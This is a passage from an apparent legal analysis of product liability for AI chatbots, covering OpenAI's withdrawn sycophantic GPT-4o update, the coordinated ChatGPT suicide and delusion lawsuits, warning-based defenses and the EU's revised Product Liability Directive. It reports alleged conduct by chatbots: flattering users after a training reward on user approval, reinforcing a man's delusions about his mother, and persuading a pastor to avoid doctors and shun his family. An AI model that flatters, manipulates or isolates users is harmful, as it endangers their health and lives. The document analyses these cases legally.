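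In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The results of its standard tests looked good, and users in a trial seemed to like the new version. A few expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for flattery and released the update anyway.

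A person harmed by the update during those few days would have an unusually good design-defect claim. OpenAI had been using the alternative design the week before and could restore it quickly. It had also identified the training choice that it believed was partly responsible.

The withdrawal helps other claimants much less. Adam Raine died on April 11, two weeks before the update. His parents' complaint is about earlier versions of GPT-4o, and OpenAI restored one of those when it withdrew the update. For people harmed later in 2025, the episode is more useful as evidence of what OpenAI knew. By May, OpenAI could not plausibly claim that it had never considered whether rewarding ChatGPT for users' approval might make it agree with them too much.

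### Can anyone trace an answer to a design choice?

A developer can object that nobody, including its own engineers, knows why the model gave the father that number. Billions of weights produced it, and no engineer wrote a rule about his medicines. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) describe a related problem with AI agents, whose independence can hide the human choices behind their actions. They suggest that courts examine how a system operates, including its safety architecture, as evidence of how much care people took.

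The father can answer the objection without explaining the model's weights. Suppose his expert repeats the daughter's question 1,000 times and the chatbot recommends an overdose 30 times. When the expert adds a dose check and repeats the test, it recommends an overdose only twice. The check would have prevented 28 of the 30 bad answers, or 93%, so it would probably have prevented the one in his case. Drug companies use much the same method to show that medicines work, often without knowing exactly how they work.

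The experiment could also weaken the father's case. If the check reduced the overdoses only from 30 to 20, it would have prevented a third of them. It might still be cheap enough that leaving it out was a defect, but the father could not show that it would probably have prevented the overdose in his case, which a civil claimant usually has to do. Similarly, the safeguard in the earlier example prevents exactly half of all serious harms, so a victim who knows nothing more about his own case can show only a 50% chance that it would have helped, when he needs to show more than 50%.

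His expert would also need the version of the model that gave the answer, its instructions and filters, and any stored memories of the user. Only the developer has all of these. The objection is therefore much stronger when the developer has not kept old versions than when it rests on a general claim that models are mysterious.

Some claimants may try to avoid weighing risks and benefits by calling a rare bad answer a manufacturing defect, meaning a departure from the intended design. Developers publish documents describing how their models should behave, and none of them intends its model to recommend an overdose. A factory that inspects its bottles carefully may know that one in 100,000 will still explode, and it must compensate the person holding that bottle. On this view, the answer the father received was the same kind of defect, and the developer would be liable for it even if it had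 taken care to prevent such answers.

The bottle physically differs from the others that left the factory, but the father's chatbot was the same as everyone else's, and the developer deliberately built it to vary its answers. Only the answer differed, so the theory works only if each answer is a separate product. Courts are least willing to accept that, since *Winter* (the mushroom guide case) and *Garcia* both distinguish products from the ideas they express. The "planned output" requirement in *Ford v. Ledesma* is a further obstacle.

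If courts treated every harmful mistake as a manufacturing defect, developers would have to pay for all of them, however good their safeguards were. This would make developers insurers, which the law has not done to makers of other products whose designs have known failure rates. For example, a drug that causes a reaction in one patient in a million has no manufacturing defect if that patient's pill was made correctly.

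AI systems can have real manufacturing defects. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that a configuration error on some of its servers had caused Claude to insert Thai or Chinese characters into answers to questions in English. Those servers were not running the model as Anthropic had designed it. If a similar fault had changed a dose in an answer, the user would have had a good claim without having to argue about alternative designs.

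### Where the ChatGPT cases stand

The largest test of these arguments is *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431), which began with the twelve suits coordinated in San Francisco. OpenAI supported the coordination, while the Raines and another claimant, First County Bank, opposed it.

The original petition covered eight suits, all involving GPT-4o. Five concern deaths by suicide, including those of Adam Raine and 17-year-old Amaurie Lacey. In the other three, the claimants say ChatGPT caused or worsened delusions. All eight allege defective design and failure to warn, under both strict liability and negligence. According to Fortune (2025), the seven suits filed in November 2025 accuse OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic and manipulative.

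The litigation has grown quickly but is still at an early stage. The February order paused the cases until a coordinating judge took over and barred new challenges to the complaints in the meantime. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026), which lists Microsoft as a defendant alongside OpenAI. By December 1 there were 33 coordinated suits, according to Focal News's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The parties were still arguing over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, so no jury is close to weighing its design.

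One of the newer suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. His family alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services when he talked about suicide. He died a year after Adam Raine, and OpenAI changed ChatGPT many times in between. The first petitioners could argue that all their cases involved the same version of the same product. With later deaths in the group, the court may have to examine several versions, and a safeguard that OpenAI had not developed in 2025 may have been available in 2026.

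Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI in October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that these suits mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims. The examples include dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice, which are much the same failures as those of the woman's chatbot. But a state that proves deception does not have to show that a better design existed.

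A federal ruling that has attracted attention has little to do with design. In 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, after ChatGPT had allegedly encouraged his belief that she was plotting against him. The bank representing her estate sued in state court, and the administrator of his estate sued in federal court. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the federal case because of the state one.

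In April 2026, Seeborg allowed the second case to continue. According to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, he reasoned that whether ChatGPT encouraged delusions in a way that caused Adams's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it did so in a way that caused Soelberg's suicide. He did not rule on whether ChatGPT is a product or whether its design was defective. His distinction could still matter at trial, because a safeguard that recognizes suicidal users might not protect a mother whose son has become convinced that she is his enemy.

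### How negligence reaches design without a product

A jury has already held technology companies liable for their designs in a social media case, *K.G.M. v. Meta*. The claimant, who was 20 at the time of the trial, testified that she began using YouTube at 6, became addicted to social media, and developed depression and a distorted view of her body. Her lawyers blamed features such as endless feeds, autoplay and notifications.

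In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury awarded the plaintiff $3 million in compensation and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70% and YouTube for 30%. Huamani and Ortutay (2026) report in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* that two of the twelve jurors consistently disagreed. The companies had blamed her home life and pointed out that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. But she only had to prove that their negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm.

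Judge Carolyn Kuhl's ruling in the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023) took strict product liability out of the case before the jury decided that Meta and YouTube had been careless in designing their platforms. The jury could decide that whether or not a platform is a product. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) is therefore misleading about the law when it describes the verdict as the first in which a jury treated social media apps as defective products.

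As Mukherjee and Chang point out, the general duty of reasonable care in negligence law applies to any actor whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm, whereas strict product liability applies to companies that sell products. A hospital that makes its nurses work dangerously long shifts can be negligent in designing the schedule, even though a schedule is not a product. If ChatGPT turns out to be a service, OpenAI could still be negligent in deciding what to reward in training or which safeguards to leave out.

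A ruling that a general-purpose model is not a product would hurt claimants less than the long dispute over that word suggests. When jurors decide whether a company was careless in leaving out a safeguard, they weigh much the same factors as in the risk-utility test, including the danger, the cost of reducing it and the inconvenience to users. In *Denny*, Judge Titone called that test "negligence-inspired" for this reason. Claimants would lose the consumer expectations test and *Barker*'s rule that the manufacturer has to justify its design. They would also have to show that the company knew or should have known about the danger.

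Internal documents can supply that proof. Kaley's lawyers showed the jury a Meta document about bringing in "tweens" to "win big with teens". The alleged warnings about GPT-4o before its release could have a similar effect, if they exist and match the plaintiffs' description. A developer would have a much better defense if its records showed that it measured a safeguard's wrong refusals, found that they did more harm than the safeguard prevented, and looked for a more precise safeguard.

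The *K.G.M.* verdict is not final. The trial judge refused to overturn it in June 2026 (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and both companies appealed in July (Twin Cities News Talk, *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict*, 2026). The case was the first of more than 20 planned test trials, and its verdict does not bind the juries in the others.

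The ChatGPT plaintiffs cannot copy the strategy exactly. The judge in *K.G.M.* told jurors to ignore the posts and videos that Kaley saw, because federal law protects platforms from liability for what their users publish. That was possible because one can discuss an endless feed without mentioning any particular post. Jurors in the Raines' case would have to read what ChatGPT wrote to Adam to decide whether its design was at fault. Many plaintiffs are therefore keeping both theories available. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), for example, alleges defective design once in strict liability and again in negligence.

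## What must users be warned about, and when is a warning not enough?

The ChatGPT plaintiffs also accuse OpenAI of failing to warn users, a claim that can be cheaper to prove than a defective design. The father who took too much painkiller would not need an expert to test a different version of the chatbot. He would argue that the developer knew its chatbot sometimes gave dangerous doses and should have warned his daughter. The developer would point to the notice, shown to every user under the text box, that the chatbot can make mistakes.

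### What the claimant has to prove

A company has a duty to warn only about risks it knew of or could have discovered. California applies this limit even in strict liability. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1991), an asbestos case, the state's Supreme Court limited the duty to risks that the best scientific knowledge of the time could reveal. Chatbot developers will rarely avoid liability on this ground, because they tell users in their own terms that the models get facts wrong.

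The duty to warn also covers only risks that users would not already recognize. Under Florida's version of this rule, as described in a 2025 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, a company has no duty to warn of a danger that is obvious to a reasonable person or that the particular user already knows about.

If the company had a duty to warn, the claimant has to show that the warning was missing or inadequate. In Florida, an adequate warning makes the possible harm apparent and is forceful enough to make a reasonable person take care in proportion to the danger. A clear warning can be inadequate if the company puts it where users are unlikely to see it.

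Finally, an adequate warning must have been likely to change what happened. The daughter would have to say, believably, that she would have called a pharmacist if properly warned. Some states help claimants by presuming that people follow adequate warnings. But a Florida claimant usually loses if the user never read the company's warning, unless the company's choices explain why the user didn't read it. The father never used the chatbot, so his case would depend on what his daughter saw. He could still sue, because Florida courts let bystanders sue over warnings that somebody else should have received.

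### Tesla's manual against Tesla's marketing

The Florida ruling comes from *Benavides v. Tesla*, a case about Autopilot, which helps a driver steer and control speed. In April 2019 George McGee was driving his Model S in Key Largo when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. It hit a parked SUV, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing nearby. She died, and he was severely injured.

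Tesla's manual contained several pages of warnings, including that drivers should never depend on the cruise control to slow the car adequately and that failing to watch the road could result in serious injury or death. McGee had never read the manual, but the car's display also told him to keep his hands on the wheel and be ready to take over.

Tesla asked Judge Beth Bloom to reject the warning claim before trial, arguing that every driver knows it is dangerous to look away from the road. Bloom thought the question was instead whether it was obvious that a driver could not rely on Autopilot to avoid a collision. McGee had testified that he thought of the system as a "copilot" and understood that it would "avoid crashes".

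Tesla's marketing made it harder to argue that the danger was obvious. An expert for the plaintiffs said that the name "Autopilot" could make drivers overconfident, and Tesla's surveys had found that many consumers thought the name meant the car could drive itself. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had claimed that cars with Autopilot were safer than human drivers. McGee did not need to have heard this, because obviousness depends on what an average consumer would think.

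Bloom also found that the display messages were closer to instructions than warnings, because they did not mention what could happen to a driver who ignored them. The manual did mention it, but only in an electronic format that the plaintiffs' expert called hard to access. Bloom left the jury to decide whether that was why McGee had not read the manual.

A developer that calls chatbot mistakes common knowledge makes much the same argument as Tesla. On Bloom's reasoning, that argument would depend on whether an ordinary user realizes that this chatbot can't be trusted to give the right dose. Advertising its score on a medical exam would make that less obvious. ChatGPT has displayed the advice "Check important info" under its text box, but this also resembles an instruction more than a warning, since it doesn't mention that a wrong answer could injure someone.

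In August 2025 the jury put the couple's losses at $129 million and held Tesla responsible for a third of that, about $43 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages (Michigan Public, 2025). The plaintiffs had challenged both Autopilot's design and its warnings, so the total does not show how much the warnings mattered.

There was also good evidence that better warnings would have made no difference. Tesla (2025) argued after the trial that the car had given McGee one audible alert and four visual ones in the 75 seconds before impact. He drove that road every week and knew about the stop sign. A driver who ignored those five alerts might well have ignored one that mentioned the risk of death.

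Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The attorneys general of those three states have asked the court to throw out the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the court limits punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation, the total would fall to about $170 million. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026).

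Warnings may protect a company from punitive damages even when it must still pay compensation. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, relies on *Tesla v. Banner*, another Autopilot case. In that case, a Florida appeals court rejected a claim for punitive damages, partly because Tesla had repeatedly warned drivers against misusing the system.

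### When a general notice was enough

OpenAI's warnings helped it win *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case in Georgia. The journalist Frederick Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarize a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. ChatGPT falsely claimed that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been involved in embezzlement (Tedone, 2026, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*). Riehl had seen disclaimers that some of ChatGPT's information might be wrong. According to the ABA Journal, he established within about an hour and a half that the claims were false, and he never published them.

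In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial. She reasoned, among other things, that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, and that Walters had not shown negligence. Walters had argued that OpenAI was careless to release ChatGPT knowing that it would make things up. Cason replied that this "would impose a standard of strict liability, not negligence" (quoted in Goldman, *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*).

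Her reasoning about negligence could help a developer in an injury case. The father could not win a negligence claim just by proving that the company knew its chatbot made mistakes. He would have to identify something a careful developer would have done differently, such as adding a warning about doses. But her reasoning is no defense to strict liability, which she distinguished from the rule she was applying.

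Her reasoning about the reasonable reader applies less well here. A false statement damages someone's reputation only if readers might believe it, so Riehl's disbelief was nearly a complete defense. In the painkiller case, the daughter believed the chatbot, and her father was hurt as a result. The notice would therefore protect the developer only if it adequately warned of that danger.

Riehl had also received much more specific warnings than a one-line disclaimer under a text box. AEI notes that ChatGPT told him it could not open the link he had provided and had no information about the period when the complaint was filed. A chatbot that confidently states a dose gives the user no such warning. *Walters* is also a trial court decision, which other courts do not have to follow.

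### One notice, hundreds of conversations

Suppose the daughter has 500 conversations with her chatbot in a year, and checking each one properly takes six minutes. Following the notice every time would take her 50 hours a year, which would remove much of the reason to use a chatbot. The same notice appears whether the chatbot has written a poem or given a lethal dose, so it doesn't help her choose what to check. If only 2% of her conversations are about medicines, following a warning that appeared just for those would take her one hour a year.

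A long run of good answers makes the notice even easier to ignore. In *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices*, Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026) use a mathematical model in which a chatbot drafts several passages of sound legal argument and then invents a court decision. They argue that the correct passages increase the danger because they build the lawyer's trust just before the mistake. The model is far simpler than a real chatbot and was not tested on users, but the point about trust is plausible without the mathematics.

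Experiments suggest that a warning's wording and placement matter. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) had 400 people answer logic and estimation problems alone, then again after seeing a language model's advice. Three ways of discouraging blind trust, including a disclaimer, reduced people's reliance on wrong advice but generally did not make them better at deciding when to follow the model.

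Doubt expressed in the answer itself had more effect in an experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in which 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the search engine began its answers with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and answered more questions correctly. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. Neither experiment followed people through months of use, over which they may stop noticing a warning.

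Suppose 10,000 people ask a chatbot about a dose and 200 get a dangerous answer. If a general notice leads 5% of people to check with a pharmacist, 190 are still at risk. If the chatbot instead warns beside the dose that an error could cause an overdose, and half the people check, 100 are still at risk. Refusing to answer protects all 200 from the chatbot's mistake but deprives the other 9,800 of a correct answer, and some of them will guess or find a worse source.

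These percentages are invented, but a developer would struggle to justify leaving out the warning beside the dose, because it takes almost no effort to display and removes no information. The Chamber of Commerce objects in its brief that more warnings lead consumers to ignore them all. That is a good reason not to put a medical warning on every answer, but it also counts against a company that relies on one permanent notice.

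A developer could hardly argue that warning people when they ask a question is impractical, because developers' models used to do it. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) found that about 26% of language models' answers to medical questions included a disclaimer in 2022, but fewer than 1% did in 2025. The newer models may have been more accurate, which would justify fewer warnings.

Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, has secured a promise of both general and topic-specific warnings. In June 2025 it began investigating whether the Chinese company DeepSeek had failed to tell users that its chatbot could produce false information, according to Reuters' *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek after commitments to warn of AI 'hallucination'* (2026). DeepSeek's only notice, which it had not translated into Italian, described its answers as "for reference only". According to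 GALA's *Transparency of Information and Generative Artificial Intelligence*, the company promised in December 2025, to end the case, that it would display a permanent Italian banner under the text box telling users to verify answers, and a second banner in the conversation when someone asked about legal, medical or financial matters.

DeepSeek also agreed to work on reducing false answers through better training data and access to reliable sources. The authority accepted similar commitments on transparency from the French developer Mistral and the company behind the chatbot service NOVA AI. The Italian Competition Authority (2026) closed all three investigations without finding that anyone had broken the law. So the cases do not establish what Italian law requires, and other developers do not have to copy the banners. But a claimant elsewhere could point to the second banner as proof that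 a developer can recognize a medical question and warn the person asking it.

### Two lawsuits over medical advice

Two suits filed against OpenAI in California in 2026 show how much depends on what the chatbot did. No court has decided whether the allegations in either suit are true.

In one lawsuit, a Florida pastor says that ChatGPT gave him dangerous medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he delayed getting care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs (as summarized in Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT developed a personal recovery plan for him, convinced him that seeing a doctor was unnecessary and might even kill him, and isolated him from relatives who urged him to go.

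A general notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes would be a weak defense to these allegations. A user who reads that notice once, and then reads for weeks that doctors are dangerous, has received two conflicting messages, and the second is longer and more personal. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI publicly described safeguards for recognizing medical crises. If it did, those statements could have weakened its warning, as Musk's allegedly did for Tesla. But a better warning might not have helped, since the pastor had allegedly stopped listening to his family. His more convincing complaint is about design, that ChatGPT should never have discouraged him from seeking care.

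The parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy who died in 2026 brought the other suit. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). OpenAI might argue that the danger of stopping such a drug is obvious, particularly to a patient. Her parents could reply, following Bloom's approach in *Benavides*, that the relevant danger was relying on ChatGPT's schedule. A patient may know that stopping suddenly is risky but believe that a gradual schedule is safe.

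A warning is more likely to matter in this case because the request was specific, and one sentence could have told her that reducing the drug without a doctor could cause fatal seizures. Her parents would still have to show that she would have listened, which is difficult because she has died and can't testify. Her conversations with ChatGPT might help. For example, if she asked whether the plan was safe, a jury could infer that a frank answer would have changed her mind.

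### When a warning does not excuse the design

A developer may be held liable even if it gives an excellent warning. Under the commentary to the Third Restatement, a company that can reasonably design a danger out of its product must do so rather than rely on a warning that leaves a significant risk.

The Texas Supreme Court applied this rule in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998). A mechanic tried to mount a 16-inch tire on a 16.5-inch rim, although a prominent label on the tire warned that this could cause severe injury or death. The tire exploded and injured him. The court upheld a verdict against the manufacturer because there was evidence that a safer design, which competitors already used, would have prevented the explosion.

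Developers can cite an older rule in the official comment to section 402A. It lets a seller assume that people will read and follow its warnings, and it treats a product as not defective if it is safe when they do. Under that rule, a chatbot developer could avoid nearly all liability by telling users to verify everything. The newer rule makes more sense for chatbots because users predictably don't verify everything.

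But it does not require a developer to prevent every error. DeepSeek told the Italian authority that no known method eliminates all false answers. If a dose check would catch nine out of ten overdoses at a reasonable cost, the developer should add the check and warn users about the rest. The warning then supplements the safer design, and it can be more precise because the developer knows which errors the check misses.

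### Warnings after release and system cards

A company may also have to warn people about dangers it discovers after a sale. Not every state recognizes this duty, but under the Third Restatement it applies when a reasonable seller would give such a warning. Courts consider whether the seller knows or should know of a substantial risk, and whether the risk is serious enough to justify the effort of warning people. They also consider whether the seller can identify the people affected, whether those people are probably unaware of the danger, and whether a warning would reach them in a useful form.

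A chatbot's developer can easily warn users by showing them a message the next time they log in, whereas a carmaker may struggle to find someone who bought a used car from a stranger. If the developer learns in June that its model has been understating the danger of combining two drugs, it could correct the model and also alert people who asked about those drugs in May. Correcting the model alone would not help someone still following the old advice.

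Developers use system cards to publish many of the risks they discover, but the readers are mostly researchers, journalists and business customers. *Benavides* suggests that even a clear warning may fail if the company puts it somewhere ordinary users won't look.

A system card can also prove what the developer knew. In its *GPT-4o System Card*, published in August 2024, OpenAI reported that some early testers had used language suggesting they were forming a bond with the model, and warned that such relationships might reduce people's need for human contact. Adam Raine died eight months later, at 16. The card would have been little use to him as a warning, but his parents can use it to argue that OpenAI had foreseen emotional dependence.

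OpenAI faced a similar tension in *Walters*. Brown and Hummel (2024), in *Judge Denies Motion to Dismiss AI Defamation Suit*, report that OpenAI cited its terms, which told users that ChatGPT "hallucinates" facts and required care in high-stakes contexts. The terms supported OpenAI's defense that it had warned people, but also confirmed that it knew about the problem.

A developer can't safely respond to this by testing less or publishing less. The duty to warn covers risks the company could have discovered, so a developer that never tested its model on questions about blood thinners may be liable for not warning about errors an ordinary test would have found. If it ran the test and kept the results private, the claimant's lawyers can demand them during the lawsuit. A developer that finds its model is often wrong about blood thinners would do better to publish the result and show it to anyone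 who mentions taking the drugs.

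## How will the EU's revised product liability law judge AI systems?

American courts still have to decide whether the chatbot that gave the father his overdose is a product. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the revised Product Liability Directive, settles that question in Europe by listing software as a product. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm from defective products. It replaces a directive from 1985 and covers products that companies put on the market after 8 December 2026. Each of the 27 member states has to write the directive's rules into its own law, so the father would sue under German or Italian law, for example.

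### Software, subscriptions and waivers

Article 4 defines "product" to include software. The directive's recitals, which explain its articles, add that software counts whether it is on the customer's device, runs in the cloud or comes as a subscription service. The developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. OpenAI's description of ChatGPT as a "software based service" would therefore be little use as a defense in the EU, although recitals guide courts without binding them.

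Any individual who suffers damage can claim, so the father does not need a subscription. Companies cannot claim for their own losses, but a health insurer that paid his hospital bill can sue in his place if national law gives it that right. The directive also covers products that a company supplies for free as part of its business, including chatbots. It excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside any commercial activity.

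Article 15 bans contract terms that limit or exclude this liability. OpenAI's cap of twelve months' fees would have no effect on a claim for the overdose, even if the daughter had taken the painkillers herself. Member states can't cap liability either. The 1985 directive let them cap a manufacturer's total liability for identical products with the same defect, as long as the cap was at least 70 million ECU, the euro's predecessor. Such a cap could have mattered a great deal for chatbots, because one bad update can reach millions of people overnight.

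### Safety rather than fitness

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety "that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. According to Recital 30, courts should judge defects by this lack of safety, not by the product's "fitness for use". Even a very clumsy letter written by a chatbot is therefore not evidence of a defect, and neither is a chatbot's refusal to answer medical questions.

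The recital also works against developers. A chatbot's skill at writing letters does not show that it is safe to ask about medicines. A court can judge the chatbot's safety without first deciding which use is the core one, so the directive avoids the main difficulty general-purpose AI creates for warranty law.

Fitness does matter for products "whose very purpose is to prevent damage". A smoke alarm that doesn't sound in a fire, for example, is unsafe because it has failed at its job. The same might be true of a "health edition" of a chatbot that a company sells to catch dangerous combinations of medicines, but not of an ordinary chatbot, which has no such purpose.

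The revised law judges a product by the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect. This standard resembles California's consumer expectations test, but the word "entitled" makes it more demanding. A European judge could agree with a developer that people expect an occasional wrong dose and still hold that they are entitled to better. The father also doesn't have to propose an alternative design.

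The directive also helps developers, because the existence of a better product, or a later version of the same one, does not by itself prove a defect. It does not set an acceptable error rate, so judges will have to decide with little guidance whether recommending a dangerous dose in one of every 10,000 answers is too often.

Article 7 tells courts to consider all the circumstances and lists nine in particular.

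| Circumstance in Article 7 | Example for a chatbot |
|---|---|
| Presentation and characteristics, including labels and instructions | Its name, its design and the notice under the text box |
| Reasonably foreseeable use | Questions about medicines |
| Ability to keep learning or gain new features | A memory of past conversations |
| Effect of other products people use with it | An email account connected to an agent |
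| When it left the manufacturer's control | A hosted model has not left it |
| Product safety requirements | Rules in the EU's AI Act |
| Recalls and other safety measures | Withdrawal of a faulty update |
| Needs of the intended users | Children, if the company sells it for homework |
| Failure to prevent damage, if that is its purpose | A health edition that misses a dangerous combination |

Foreseeable use matters most for a general-purpose system. Recital 46 defines it to include the use the manufacturer describes, the ordinary use that follows from the product's design, and any use that could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". Recital 31 also includes some misuse, such as the mistakes of a distracted machine operator or a child. Terms that forbid relying on medical answers would give a developer little protection if its usage records showed millions of medical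 questions.

Warnings are part of a product's presentation, but under recital 31 they aren't enough to make an otherwise defective product safe. A developer therefore can't escape liability just by listing everything that might go wrong.

Under recital 32 of the directive, a manufacturer that designs a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable if that behavior causes harm. This answers the objection that no engineer wrote a rule about the father's medicines.

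Courts judge a product's safety as of a date that depends on when the manufacturer gives up control of it. For a traditional car, that date is the day it went on the market. But a manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates, so the developer of a hosted chatbot never gives up control. If a chatbot goes on sale in January without a dose check, and such checks are standard by September, a court could find it defective in September even if it met reasonable expectations in January. A model that people download and run on their own machines may leave the developer's control much earlier.

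### Is a wrong dose a defect or mere information?

The father's hardest problem is that the chatbot's words caused his harm. Recital 13 excludes information from the definition of a product and gives the content of media files and e-books as examples. A developer would cite this along with *Krone*, a ruling about bad health advice in a newspaper.

In December 2016 the Austrian newspaper *Kronen-Zeitung* printed a herbal column that recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain. reuschlaw's *Advocate General at the ECJ* recounts that the column told readers to leave it on for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader followed the advice, suffered a toxic skin reaction and sued the publisher.

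In *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021), a case referred by Austria's Supreme Court, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a newspaper containing inaccurate health advice is not a defective product. It treated the advice as a service. According to 2TG's *Is advice in a newspaper a product?* (2021), a note from a barristers' chambers, the court reasoned that a defect has to lie in characteristics of the product itself, and nothing was wrong with the paper or the ink.

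A developer can argue that the overdose case is like the horseradish column. The daughter asked for advice, got the wrong dose and acted on it, and the software did not physically act on her father. If he could recover damages without proving fault, he would be better off than someone who had read the same dose in an e-book, although the words and the injury were identical. Legislators plausibly wrote recital 13 to keep cases about bad advice out of product liability.

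The father would argue that the program is the defective product and that its answer is only evidence of the defect. The advice in *Krone* was unrelated to the newspaper that carried it, but a chatbot generates its advice. Because generating answers is most of what it does, those answers reflect its own characteristics. Recital 13 describes software as capable of causing damage "through its execution", and this program was executing when it made up the dose. No file contained that dose until his daughter asked, whereas an e-book's error is already in the file before anyone opens it.

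Other parts of the directive support him. A smoke alarm protects people only by warning them of a fire, yet it can be defective if it fails to do so. Recital 17 treats the live traffic data in a navigation system as a component of the product. If wrong traffic data can make a navigation system defective, wrong doses can presumably make a chatbot defective. The directive treats software as a product whether or not it comes in a device, which answers a developer who objects that alarms and navigation systems are usually physical devices.

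The father has the better argument. Most chatbots do little except produce text, so under the developer's reading, calling AI systems products would hardly affect them. But the father's argument does not cover everything a chatbot displays. If a chatbot finds the horseradish column online and quotes it accurately with a link, the mistake is the columnist's and *Krone* should apply. A summary that repeats the error as the chatbot's own advice is harder to classify.

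The Court of Justice decided *Krone* under the 1985 directive, which did not mention software. *Product Liability for Information products?*, a journal article on the ruling, calls the court's answer correct but does not endorse all its arguments. Until a national court refers a chatbot case to the Court of Justice, judges in different countries could reach opposite conclusions.

### From a plausible claim to a presumption

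The father has to prove the defect, his injury and the link between them. Articles 9 and 10 make this easier in several steps.

The claimant at first needs only enough facts and evidence to make his claim plausible. The saved conversation and his hospital records would probably be enough. The court must then order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, but only as much as is necessary and proportionate. The court can also require the developer to compile new documents from the evidence it has, such as a table of every test involving painkillers, and to present them in an understandable form. The judge can protect trade secrets by restricting who sees them.

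Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), lawyers at Reed Smith, point out that this duty will be a large change in countries that have had little or no disclosure before trial. They add that Belgium's government has acknowledged that the duty goes beyond its current rules.

If the developer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the chatbot was defective. That gives companies a strong reason to hand over the model version, instructions and filters that produced the answer. But the duty covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so a developer that deleted the old version before anyone complained might have nothing to hand over. The directive also leaves the penalties for breaking disclosure rules largely to national law.

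The father can also get the same presumption by showing that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or that an "obvious malfunction" injured him during foreseeable use. The directive's example of a malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes. Unlike American law, the directive does not separate manufacturing defects from design defects, so the father could argue that recommending ten times the safe dose is an obvious malfunction. That would be harder to argue if the dose were only slightly too high for a man of his age.

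Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the injury if the injury is typical of that defect. For example, poisoning is a typical result of overstated doses.

The father can rely on another presumption if the case is so complex that he still faces "excessive difficulties" after disclosure. He then has to show only that a defect, or its link to his injury, is likely. Recital 48 lists machine learning and the need to explain an AI system's inner workings as possible sources of such difficulty. He would not have to explain what makes the chatbot hard to understand, or prove that the difficulty exists.

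Suppose his expert gets the same 30 overdoses in 1,000 answers as in the American example, but only from a slightly later version of the model, and can't tell why. A court that normally requires a high degree of probability might reject this evidence, but the evidence could be enough to show that a defect was likely. The directive doesn't define "likely" as a percentage, so national courts may set different thresholds.

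The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. It might produce a log showing that the chatbot gave the correct dose, or medical evidence that a different drug caused the illness. The father's position is therefore weaker in one respect than under *Barker*, the California loader case, where a manufacturer must always justify a design that caused an injury.

A European claimant may find causation easier to prove, though. In the American example of a safeguard that prevents half of all injuries, the victim could not show that it would probably have prevented his. The European claimant can describe the defect as the chatbot's tendency to recommend dangerous doses rather than the absence of a safeguard. He would then need to show that the dose he took made him ill, which his doctors can do.

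### Risks that nobody could discover

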